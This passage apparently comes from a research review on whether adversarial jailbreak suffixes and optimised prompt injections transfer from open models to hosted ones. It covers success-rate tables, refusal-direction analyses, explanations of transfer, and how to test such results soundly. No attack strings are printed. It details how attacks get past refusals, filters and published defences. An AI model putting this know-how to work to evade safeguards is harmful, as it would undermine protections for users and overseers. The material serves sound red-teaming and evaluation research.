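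The test used the same 25 requests as the search, which favoured the suffixes. Even so, the average gain over the baseline was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had preference optimisation. Transfer also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, although that model had no preference optimisation either.

The team also built suffixes on the six preference-optimised models, alone and in pairs, because suffixes from a well-defended source model might work more widely. These didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa.

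Many of these suffixes barely worked on their own source model, so testing them on other models reveals little about transfer. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average gain was only 4 percentage points, and two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers after 24 hours of searching. Better suffixes may exist, since the 2023 team had reported an 88% success rate for a universal suffix on the smaller Llama-2 model, but its looser scoring probably explains part of the difference.

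On hosted models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They didn't draw strong conclusions from either result, because OpenAI could have trained its models against known suffixes or added filters without announcing it. Using a stronger attack, Huang, Shah and colleagues reported success rates of 90% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 86% on GPT-4o-mini, 76% on GPT-4o and 66% on o3-mini (*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, 2025).

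### Prompt injections built on a small Qwen model

Hofer and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of hosted models. They optimised prompt injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's, and chose only pairs for which at least some injections had worked on Qwen3-4B. Each pair had injections from four search runs with different seeds, and the team tried every injection six times on each target, for 480 trials per target.

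The team tested injections made for a single task pair and universal ones, which it had optimised over 18 pairs at once.

| Target | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% each | below 2% each |

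The source rates are high because of how the team selected the pairs. On the full set of 80 pairs, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B in only 23% to 24% of trials.

The drop between the Qwen models and the others is too large to be sampling error, but the rates for the Qwen models may overstate the effect of the optimised strings, because each injection also contains the attacker's instruction in plain English. On Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone succeeded in about a quarter of the tests involving Slack, a messaging program, and a fifth of those involving banking, but almost never in the other two settings. The transfer rates don't subtract the instruction's own success rate on each target, so part of the 22% to 36% may not be due to GCG.

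Gemini's 7.7% success rate is also less reliable than it looks. It represents 37 successes in 480 trials, and one task pair that worked every time would supply 24 of them. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other hosted models do, but two unusually easy task pairs would produce the same figure.

### Jailbreak suffixes in 2026

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured jailbreak transfer from three open models, using an earlier attack designed to transfer better than plain GCG. GPT-4o scored the replies. The table gives the success rates for suffixes from the ordinary versions of the source models.

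| Target | From Qwen-2.5-7B | From Llama-3-8B | From Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 89% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | 3% | 16% | 2% |

The paper is mainly about a defence, a small add-on to the weights that leads the search for a suffix towards dead ends. It therefore also reports transfer from source models with the defence added. For the Llama source, the defence lowered the average success rate on the three hosted models from 15.0% to 10.7%. It left the average unchanged for Qwen and raised it slightly for Vicuna. The rates with the defence reflect its effect on the suffixes an attacker can find, so they are not ordinary transfer rates.

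The table has no row for requests without a suffix, but the Vicuna column gives a partial baseline for Gemini. If Gemini had been willing to answer a fifth of these requests anyway, Vicuna's suffixes should have scored about 20% as well, unless they made refusals more likely. The evidence of transfer to Yi-1.5-9B-Chat is more doubtful. Its rates of 47% and 48% with suffixes from two quite different models could mean that it answers about half of the requests whenever odd text follows them, as Vicuna seemed to do in the experiments by Eddoubi and colleagues.

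*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) includes a baseline of direct requests with no suffix. On GPT-4.1, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31.33% of the time and direct requests 16.33%, so the suffixes added 15 percentage points. On GPT-5, both rates were zero. About half of the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 therefore came from requests that GPT-4.1 answered without any attack.

The 31.33% for GPT-4.1 and the 11% for GPT-4.1-Mini come from different attacks, source models and scoring methods, so they aren't evidence that the smaller model is safer. Even on one target, the result can depend heavily on the test set. *AnchorRep* reports that suffixes from 20 source models succeeded on Mistral-7B 36% of the time with AdvBench requests. With HarmBench requests and five source models, the rate was 11.8%.

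Some suffixes fail to transfer at all. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that suffixes made on Mistral-7B had a success rate of zero on Gemma models, even though the search had reached an average loss of 0.053 on Mistral-7B, close to the minimum of zero.

The newest hosted models in these tests came out in 2025. These rates may not apply to models released in 2026, since the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes fell from 31% to zero between two OpenAI models released within months of each other.

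### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues tried to explain transfer by examining the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes a token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a change in the activations as a movement in some direction.

Researchers can find a direction linked to refusal by running many harmful and harmless requests and recording the activations at the last token of each. They then calculate

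refusal direction = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding this direction to a model's activations for a harmless request made the model refuse, and that subtracting it made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

Ball and colleagues use it to define three quantities. Prompt alignment measures how far the activations for a request, without any suffix, point in the refusal direction. Suffix push is the amount by which a suffix reduces that alignment. Orthogonal shift is the distance that the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction. If *a* stands for the activations without the suffix, *b* for those with it and *r* for the refusal direction, then

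prompt alignment = a · r

suffix push = a · r − b · r

orthogonal shift = length of the part of (b − a) at right angles to r

The dot means the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. For example, suppose an invented model has only two activations and a refusal direction of (1, 0). A request produces activations of (5, 1), and adding a suffix changes them to (2, 5). The prompt alignment is 5, the push is 3 because the first number fell from 5 to 2, and the orthogonal shift is 4 because the second rose from 1 to 5.

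### What the successful suffixes had in common

To see which quantities correlate with success, Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They did this for four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

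They analysed these with logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success when the others stay the same. The regression also accounted for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. In the table, a positive coefficient means that higher values are associated with more success. The last row gives the share of the variation in success explained by the three quantities and their interactions.

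| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when push increases by one standard deviation. For Qwen, the coefficient of 3.05 means the odds are multiplied by about 21, which would raise a 2% chance of success to 30%. For Llama 3.2, the odds are multiplied by 2.9, which would raise a 2% chance to about 6%.

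Suffix push was the only quantity with a clear effect in the same direction on all four models. Orthogonal shift helped on two and hurt on the other two. When the team analysed each quantity by itself, prompt alignment mattered only for Vicuna.

This pattern follows partly from the definition of push, which is the alignment before the suffix is added minus the alignment after. If two requests receive the same push, the one that started with the higher alignment also ends with the higher alignment. The negative coefficients for alignment and the positive ones for push therefore reflect much the same finding, that a model tends to refuse if its activations still point towards refusal after the suffix is added. This describes well what a working suffix does to a model, but it doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model should have the same effect on another.

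The subject of the requests mattered very little. Similarity between the request a suffix was made for and the request it was tried on, such as both being about fraud, explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether these relationships are causal. When they changed GCG's loss to reward push as well as an affirmative opening, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14%. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65% in a smaller test. In both cases they tried six reward strengths, and too strong a reward made the attack worse. These are large relative gains, but each is the best of six results on the same 20 requests, so luck probably contributed.

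In the other experiment, they reworded requests to change the prompt alignment. Higher alignment correlated with lower success, as expected, but only weakly (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). Alignment accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success between rewordings.

### Why Llama's suffixes worked on Qwen

Most of that analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model. When Ball and colleagues moved suffixes between models, those from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than those from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. From Llama to Qwen, push and alignment predicted success much as they had within Qwen. In the other direction, no predictor was statistically significant, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

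Llama 3.2 is harder to break than Qwen, so a suffix that succeeds on it may have to be unusually strong, and so also work on Qwen. But Qwen was also the model on which suffixes transferred most easily between requests. It may be vulnerable to almost any GCG suffix, in which case Llama's suffixes would not need to be unusually strong to work on it.

Du and colleagues made a fairer comparison by sending suffixes from several source models to the same targets. Their attack succeeded less often on Llama-3-8B than on the other two source models, but the suffixes from Llama-3-8B did better than those from Qwen on six of the seven targets. This is decent evidence that a resistant source model can produce more transferable suffixes, though it comes from only three source models. Meade and colleagues got poor results from resistant source models, but their searches often failed to break the source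 model itself, so their results don't necessarily contradict this.

### Training on another model's outputs

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this could explain why suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Training a model to imitate another's replies might also make the two models' activations more alike, so that a string with a strong effect on one has a similar effect on the other.

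*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested this by training source models on the target model's replies to harmless requests. The source and target then had more similar activations, and jailbreaks transferred better between them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the source model themselves and saw transfer rise. It also shows that the source doesn't have to copy the target's refusals for transfer to improve.

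It's less clear that imitation explains the famous result on GPT-3.5. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Vicuna's suffixes succeeded on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 14% for suffixes from Llama-3-8B. If suffixes transferred mainly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT, Vicuna's should have worked best of the three sources. This comparison would be misleading if OpenAI had trained later versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo against the well-known Vicuna suffixes, which it might have done. But even in 2023, the combined prompts succeeded on nearly half of the requests to Claude 1 and two-thirds of those to PaLM-2, although Vicuna wasn't an imitation of either model.

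### Models from the same family

The results from Hofer and colleagues suggest that a shared model family is important for suffix transfer, perhaps because related models tend to have the same tokeniser, chat template and training data.

The other studies show that a common family isn't enough for suffixes to transfer reliably. In the test by Du and colleagues, suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B did worst on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 3%, and suffixes from Llama-3-8B did better on that model. Meade and colleagues saw no reliable transfer between two sizes of Llama-2-Chat.

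*AnchorRep* measured how similar the models in each pair are, mainly with centred kernel alignment. This measure checks whether prompts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. A value of 1 means the two patterns match, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Among pairs from the same family, more similar pairs tended to have more transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Among pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have slightly less transfer.

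Three other measures of similarity gave the same split, with positive correlations within families and negative ones between them. This seriously weakens similarity as a general explanation, because a suffix aimed at a private model usually has to transfer between families. A study that pooled all pairs could also find a positive correlation even if similarity didn't help at all between families.

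The paper nevertheless argues that shared patterns of activations cause transfer, partly because its defence reduces both the similarity in activations and the success of transferred suffixes. The defence trains a model so that its activations for harmful requests differ from those of another model, and the success rate of transferred suffixes on Mistral-7B fell from 36% to about 1%. But the training also encourages refusal directly. When the researchers switched off the part of the training that reduces similarity, transferred suffixes still failed, although the model refused many more harmless requests. The defence also protected Mistral-7B against GCG suffixes optimised on the defended model itself, which did not have to transfer. The experiments are better evidence that the defence works than that similar activations cause transfer.

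### The method of safety training

Meade and colleagues think the most important factor is how developers train a model to refuse. Their best evidence is a model they made by training the base version of Llama-2-7B (before any chat training) on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without suffixes, this copy gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average, and Llama-2-7B-Chat gave none. But GCG broke the copy within the first few rounds, while it made slow progress on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

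The two models have the same architecture, tokeniser and early training, so none of these can explain the difference. Preference optimisation is a plausible cause, but the original may also have had more safety training of every kind. Either way, the experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse ordinary harmful requests without becoming robust to suffixes.

The same split appeared with transferred suffixes. The team took suffixes from 21 sets of source models and looked at the best set for each target. Even the best set had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while suffixes often transferred to Koala-7B, which also learned by imitating other models.

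However, preference optimisation can't fully explain the results for hosted models. Meade and colleagues count GPT-3.5 among the models trained this way, yet suffixes transferred to it in 2023 and again in their test. By contrast, OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted suffixes without being trained this way.

### Suffixes that fit the source too closely

GCG keeps any change that lowers the loss on the source model, even if the improvement depends on a quirk that no other model shares. A longer search could therefore make a suffix transfer less well even as it improves on the source model. Transfer fell during the second half of one of the 2023 searches. The suffixes that had a nearly perfect loss on Mistral-7B but no success on Gemma also fit this explanation, although they could have failed for other reasons.

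The universal injections from Hofer and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They did worse than single-task injections on the source model, at 47.5% against 61.3%, but better on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their success rate, while the single-task injections kept two-fifths. The two kinds did about equally well on the Qwen model that reasons at length. The better transfer is consistent with universal searches avoiding fragile strings, but the extra computation could also have helped, since a universal search took about 22 hours per run, compared with an hour and a half for a single task.

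If suffixes do overfit to the source model, the gradients may not be the cause. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens, the attack on Qwen3-4B worked at least as well, succeeding in about 33% of trials instead of 25%. Both versions chose among the candidate tokens by their loss on the source model, and that choice alone could favour suffixes that work only on that model. The team didn't report whether the suffixes found with random tokens transferred better.

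### Which explanations researchers have tested on hosted models

Nobody outside the provider can measure the refusal direction in a private hosted model, or how similar its activations are to a source model's, because the API doesn't return activations. Ball and colleagues and *AnchorRep* used only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Their findings might hold for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the low transfer rates on those models are no evidence either way.

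Overfitting is easier to study, because a tester can compare suffixes made in different ways using only the models' replies. The comparison of single-task and universal injections on Gemini is a small test of this kind. The results on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 add little, because both kinds of injection almost always failed on those models.

Hofer and colleagues partly tested the family explanation. Their Qwen targets all had public weights, while their targets from other families were all commercial hosted models, so the two groups differed in family, safety training and possibly filters. Size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because the injections still worked on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. To separate the effect of family from the effects of a commercial service, the team would have needed to test a large open model from another developer, running on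 the same software as the Qwen models.

The evidence from hosted models is even weaker for imitation and the method of safety training. GPT-3.5 is the only hosted target in these studies with a well-known imitator among the source models, and the results against GPT-3.5 changed completely between 2023 and 2026. Providers rarely publish enough about their safety training for an outsider to compare two hosted models that differ only in that training.

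## What a transfer result does and does not establish

A single well-documented success can prove a narrow claim about a hosted system, but thousands of failures may still have several explanations.

### One repeatable success

Suppose a hosted model fully answers a request with a suffix attached, does so again in 6 of the next 10 attempts, and a person who reads the replies agrees that they comply. This establishes that the deployed system, as configured that day, could produce that output. The tester needs no benchmark or confidence interval, because one counterexample refutes the claim that the system never answers such requests. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

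One real success would prove the same point, but repeats are still worth running. They make it less likely that the result came from a logging error or a stray reply from another model, and they give other people a realistic chance of reproducing it.

The 60% rate in this example describes one request. If the tester chose that request because it worked, the rate is almost useless for predicting how the suffix will perform on another. To estimate a rate for other requests, the tester would need to use new ones that were not used to find or choose the suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating what counts as a success, which population of requests the rate describes, and what access and resources the attacker has.

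Testing an attack on new requests about familiar subjects may not show whether it works on unfamiliar ones. Hofer and colleagues used TAP, the search that queries the target model, to build prompt injections meant to work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, the injections worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks from the three settings used in the search. They never worked in a fourth setting, travel booking. Someone who tested only the first three settings could have reported an accurate success rate for them but wrongly expected the injections to work in the fourth.

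### Whether the suffix made the difference

When a model answers a request with a suffix attached, the suffix may not be the cause. The model might have answered without it, or any odd text might have had the same effect. The table gives invented results for 200 fresh requests, each sent once in each of four versions.

| Version of the request | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 6 | 3% |
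| A random string of equal length | 16 | 8% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 20 | 10% |
| The optimised suffix | 36 | 18% |

The suffix added 15 percentage points to the success rate, but a random string added 5. The optimisation therefore accounts for about 10 points, if the random string was typical. It's better to use several random strings, since one might be unusually effective or disruptive. Hofer and colleagues included a random control, which placed random characters around the attacker's instruction with the same token budget as GCG. Both GCG and TAP clearly beat it on Qwen3-4B.

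The plain instruction is a useful control because GCG sometimes produces readable text. Zou and colleagues found a phrase in one of their suffixes that roughly told the model to start its reply with an agreement. If such a phrase accounts for most of the suffix's effect, the strange tokens around it contribute little. In the invented results, the suffix beats the plain instruction by eight points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points if the tester ignores the pairing of requests. This is decent evidence that the suffix has an effect beyond that of the plain instruction, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

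Each control also needs the same number of attempts as the suffix, counting any human rewording. The 2023 paper's example of Claude 2 complying came from a conversation in which a hand-written exchange preceded the attack. It shows that the combination worked, but not that the suffix would have worked alone or that the exchange would have failed without the suffix.

### Whether the output would help anyone cause harm

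Requests in a benchmark can be labeled harmful even when a good answer would be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had written to violate providers' usage policies. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. One of the "adult content" requests asked for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two. The other team had presented the high success rate in this category as a failure to enforce the policy.

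A model can give a forbidden answer that is useless. An expert in the subject, who doesn't know which requests had a suffix, needs to check whether the instructions are correct and complete enough to follow, and whether they would help a novice more than public sources do. A chemist, for example, probably couldn't judge a reply about computer viruses.

Automated ratings of helpfulness are a weaker substitute. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to rate how much each reply would help someone with the original harmful aim, from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help). The paper's main score counts every rating above 1, so a vague or indirect hint counts as much as complete instructions.

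GPT-4.1's ratings, reduced to a yes or no, agreed with the reference labels on 89% of a validation set. But half of the set's 600 examples paired a request with a reply to something else, and those replies should be easy to recognise as unhelpful. A high score could therefore mean that many replies were slightly relevant, and it doesn't measure how many would enable a crime.

### The model and the system around it

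Meade and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but gave two reasons not to rely on the results. OpenAI might have patched the models against these suffixes without saying so, and the pipeline may include components outsiders don't know about, such as input filters, output filters and system prompts. Either could change the success rate, so the results may not show how suffixes transfer between models in general.

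These are good reasons to use open models when studying what makes a model robust. But people use and attack the deployed system. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs to know what that system will do, and a filter that blocks an attack protects the customers just as well as a refusal would. It is also fair to count a secret patch as part of the system, as long as the report doesn't claim that it protects against more than the tests covered.

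In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed what appeared to be a content filter in Claude's chat interface that didn't apply to the API. If so, two people could have sent the same suffix to the same version of Claude on the same day, one through the chat interface and one through the API, and correctly reported different results. A report that names only "Claude" leaves out which one the tester used.

A tester usually learns more about the model from a success than from a failure. Forbidden text reaches the tester only if a model wrote it and every filter let it through. If none arrives, the model may have refused, or it may have complied and a filter blocked its answer. A success still doesn't prove that the model would have complied on its own, because hidden instructions can make an attack easier, and the reply may have come from a different model.

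### What can explain a failure

If every trial with a set of suffixes fails, the tester knows that those strings failed on those requests. Robust training is one possible reason, and the table lists others.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Robust training | New strings and attacks designed for the target also fail, with no sign of a filter |
| A filter | The reply reports a block, or the same suffix on a harmless request also triggers one |
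| A patch against published strings | Published strings fail, but new ones made by the same method work |
| Faulty delivery | The suffix also fails on its source model behind a similar server |
| A poor suffix | The suffix fails on its source model even with the exact tokens from the search |
| A confused or incapable model | The model also fails at harmless tasks with the suffix, or at the same kind of task without it |
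| Too few trials | The upper limit on the success rate is still high enough to matter |

Several of these can be true at once. For example, a filter could block half of the trials while the model refused the rest.

An attack can fail because the model is confused or too weak to carry it out. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes together, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the request and asked for clarification, which lowered the success rate even though the model had not recognised an attack. Gemma3-4B resisted prompt injection better than Qwen3-4B but was worse at its users' ordinary tasks. Hofer and colleagues suggest that its apparent robustness may partly come from trouble with complicated instructions that involve tools.

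Patches are harder to identify from outside. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their attack before publishing it, and predicted that their examples would probably stop working. They didn't measure whether they did. A provider could block the exact published strings, train the model on them, or train it on many suffixes of the same kind. Blocking the strings would stop people from copying an attack out of a paper but do little against a new suffix. Training on many similar suffixes might protect against many unpublished ones.

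A tester can partly separate these cases by comparing published suffixes with new ones from the same search method and source models, on the same requests. If only the published suffixes fail, the likely reason is a narrow patch. If both kinds fail, the tester can't tell whether the cause is broad training against suffixes, ordinary safety training, or a filter that detects gibberish.

Meade and colleagues built new suffixes with GCG, the 2023 method, and still saw little transfer to GPT-4, so a list of banned strings can't be the whole explanation. This is limited evidence, because they used different requests and a different judge from Zou and colleagues. They also write that they aren't claiming well-defended models have no transferable suffixes, only that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

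### Failed transfer and robustness

The agent study by Hofer and colleagues shows that a failed transfer test can understate a model's vulnerability. GCG strings made on open models succeeded on GPT-5 in under 1% of trials. On the same 80 task pairs, TAP succeeded in 4.5% of trials with injections built for one pair at a time and 4.7% with universal ones. The single-pair injections succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs, and the universal ones did so on 30%.

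The paper describes the 30% as success within four attempts, but each attempt was a separate search that produced an injection, and the team tested each injection six times. Four single trials with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of the pairs (4 × 4.7%). The 30% must therefore include successes from the repeated tests, which gave an attacker up to 24 chances per pair. The universal injections never worked on travel tasks, so all the successes came from the other three settings, where the injections broke about 40% of the pairs.

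This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of querying the target, because TAP and GCG also produce very different text, and TAP did better even on Qwen3-4B, where both had direct access. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to build injections with TAP on Qwen3-4B and send them unchanged to GPT-5. But the result does show that GPT-5 had a vulnerability to automated attacks that the transferred strings had not revealed.

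When the team replaced the language model that wrote TAP's injections with a weaker one, the success rate of the universal injections on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A tester with only the weaker model might have concluded that GPT-5 resisted TAP too.

Human attackers have produced a similar pattern. Hofer and colleagues cite a large public competition in which 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen failed on every closed model. But agents from every model family were vulnerable to prompt injection in that competition, so resisting those 95 attacks didn't mean the closed models were safe from others.

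The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got success rates above 90% against most of the defences. The table shows some of the results.

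| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign (trains the model to ignore injections) | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | — | 71% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter, with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | — | Above 90% |

Most of the fixed attacks weren't transferred suffixes, so this evidence about GCG is indirect. The adapted attacks also had advantages that a tester of a hosted model may lack, such as seeing a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Human red-teamers had a 100% success rate on a selected set of tests, compared with 69% for an automated search, partly because over 500 people took part in the team's contest. The original claims of robustness are still wrong, because a robust defence must also work against attackers who adapt.

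Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is to try hard to break it and fail. On this view, a failed attack is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it was likely to succeed against a weak system. A suffix developed on an unrelated open model is unlikely to work even against some vulnerable systems, so its failure is very weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if experienced attackers spend weeks on the same system, with feedback from every attempt, and also fail.

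A failed transfer still has some practical value. It shows that an attacker can't break the system just by copying the tested suffixes, and that may stop people with little skill or patience. Nasr and colleagues make a similar case for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks even though they bypassed every filter they tested.

### Comparing providers

Sending the same suffixes to two providers may not be a fair comparison, because the suffixes may suit one model better than the other. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations, for instance, may have made GPT-3.5 look unusually vulnerable compared with Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates would rise. Without such a test, we can't tell from their results how much of the gap between providers came from the choice of source model.

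The choice of source model can reverse the ranking of target models. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues, suffixes from a Qwen model worked much better on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on GPT-4.1-Mini, while those from Vicuna did slightly worse on Gemini. The second difference was small enough to be noise, but a report based on Qwen alone would still have given a very different impression of how the providers compare than one based on Vicuna alone.

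Judge errors can also bias a comparison between providers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds exactly half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often classified a particular safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

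Differences in the judge's error rates between systems distort the comparison more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 2% on both systems, and the judge detects 95% of successes on both but wrongly accepts 1% of failures on the first and 5% on the second, the measured rates will be about 2.9% and 6.8%. The second system will appear more than twice as vulnerable as the first. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

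A fair comparison also needs suffixes from several model families, the same number of attempts on each system, and tests run at about the same time. Even then, the result ranks the providers only on attacks of this kind. A provider that blocks strange text may do well against GCG but badly against fluent prompts.

### Comparing dates

Researchers still use suffixes made on Vicuna. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues used them as the GCG baseline against two hosted models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview, whose names refer to versions from late 2023 and early 2024. The suffixes scored 0.20 on GPT-3.5 and 0.05 on GPT-4. The team's own attack, which tries different approaches on the target before choosing one, scored 0.45 on GPT-3.5 and 0.52 on GPT-4.

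These scores are useful for judging whether the new attack beats transferred GCG suffixes, but they don't measure how well GCG could do with the same access. The new attack could send the target 50 trial prompts per request before the scored test began. The GCG suffixes came from a search on another model and could not be adjusted to the target.

The scores also depend on a filter that the researchers added to every model. A reply counted only if it passed the filter and GPT-4.1 rated it at least slightly helpful. GCG scored 0.15 on Vicuna, below its score on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna complied with nearly everything in the unfiltered tests of 2023. GPT-4's score of 0.05 is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 itself refused 95% of the requests.

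Reusing old suffixes is an even worse way to measure progress over time. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10 out of 100 suffixes, and the two sets of 10 are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the 10 suffixes that worked on the older model, the attack success rate will be 100% on that model and about 10% on the newer one, so the newer model will look far safer even though it is equally vulnerable.

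Nasr and colleagues criticise the same habit in tests of defences, which often reuse prompts that worked against earlier models. Once the prompts are public, developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A falling success rate could then mean that models have become more robust, that they were trained on these particular prompts, or that they have less in common with Vicuna.

It's better to make new suffixes for each test date, using current open models as sources and keeping the search method and budget the same. The new source models may be harder to break, so the tester should also report success on them and run the old suffixes alongside the new ones. If only the old suffixes have become less effective, the newer systems have probably adapted to those strings.

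Wu and colleagues also tested their own attack, which chooses a new approach for each target. It scored 0.48 on GPT-4.1 and 0.52 on the older GPT-4. Both tests used the same filter, so the scores suggest that GPT-4.1 is only slightly better at resisting this attack. They don't rule out the possibility that old GCG suffixes stopped working over the same period.

### Claims and the evidence they need

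| Claim | Evidence needed | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| The system could produce this output | A saved reply that a person has read, preferably repeated, with the date and configuration | "The suffix breaks this model" |
| The suffix works on a given share of similar requests | Fresh requests, a stated number of attempts and an interval | Applying the rate to every harmful request |
| The optimised string caused the successes | Trials with no suffix, random strings and equal rewording, all with the same number of attempts | Treating the whole success rate as the suffix's effect |
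| The output would help someone cause harm | Assessment by an expert who doesn't know which requests had a suffix | Treating every compliant reply as dangerous |
| The system resists these strings | Checks on delivery and an upper limit on the success rate | "The system is immune to GCG" |
| The model's training made it robust | Tests without filters, and a comparison with a model trained differently | Crediting the model with a filter's work |
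| The provider patched the published strings | New and published strings tested side by side, ideally before and after the change | Treating any later failure as proof of a patch |
| The system is robust to determined attackers | Serious attempts by skilled people and by attacks adapted to the system, nearly all unsuccessful | Citing failed transfer as proof |
| One provider's system is safer than another's | Several source models, equal attempts and a judge checked on each system | Ranking providers by one set of suffixes |
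| Newer systems are safer than older ones | New attacks built with the same budget for each date, plus the old strings | Reading a lower rate for old suffixes as general progress |
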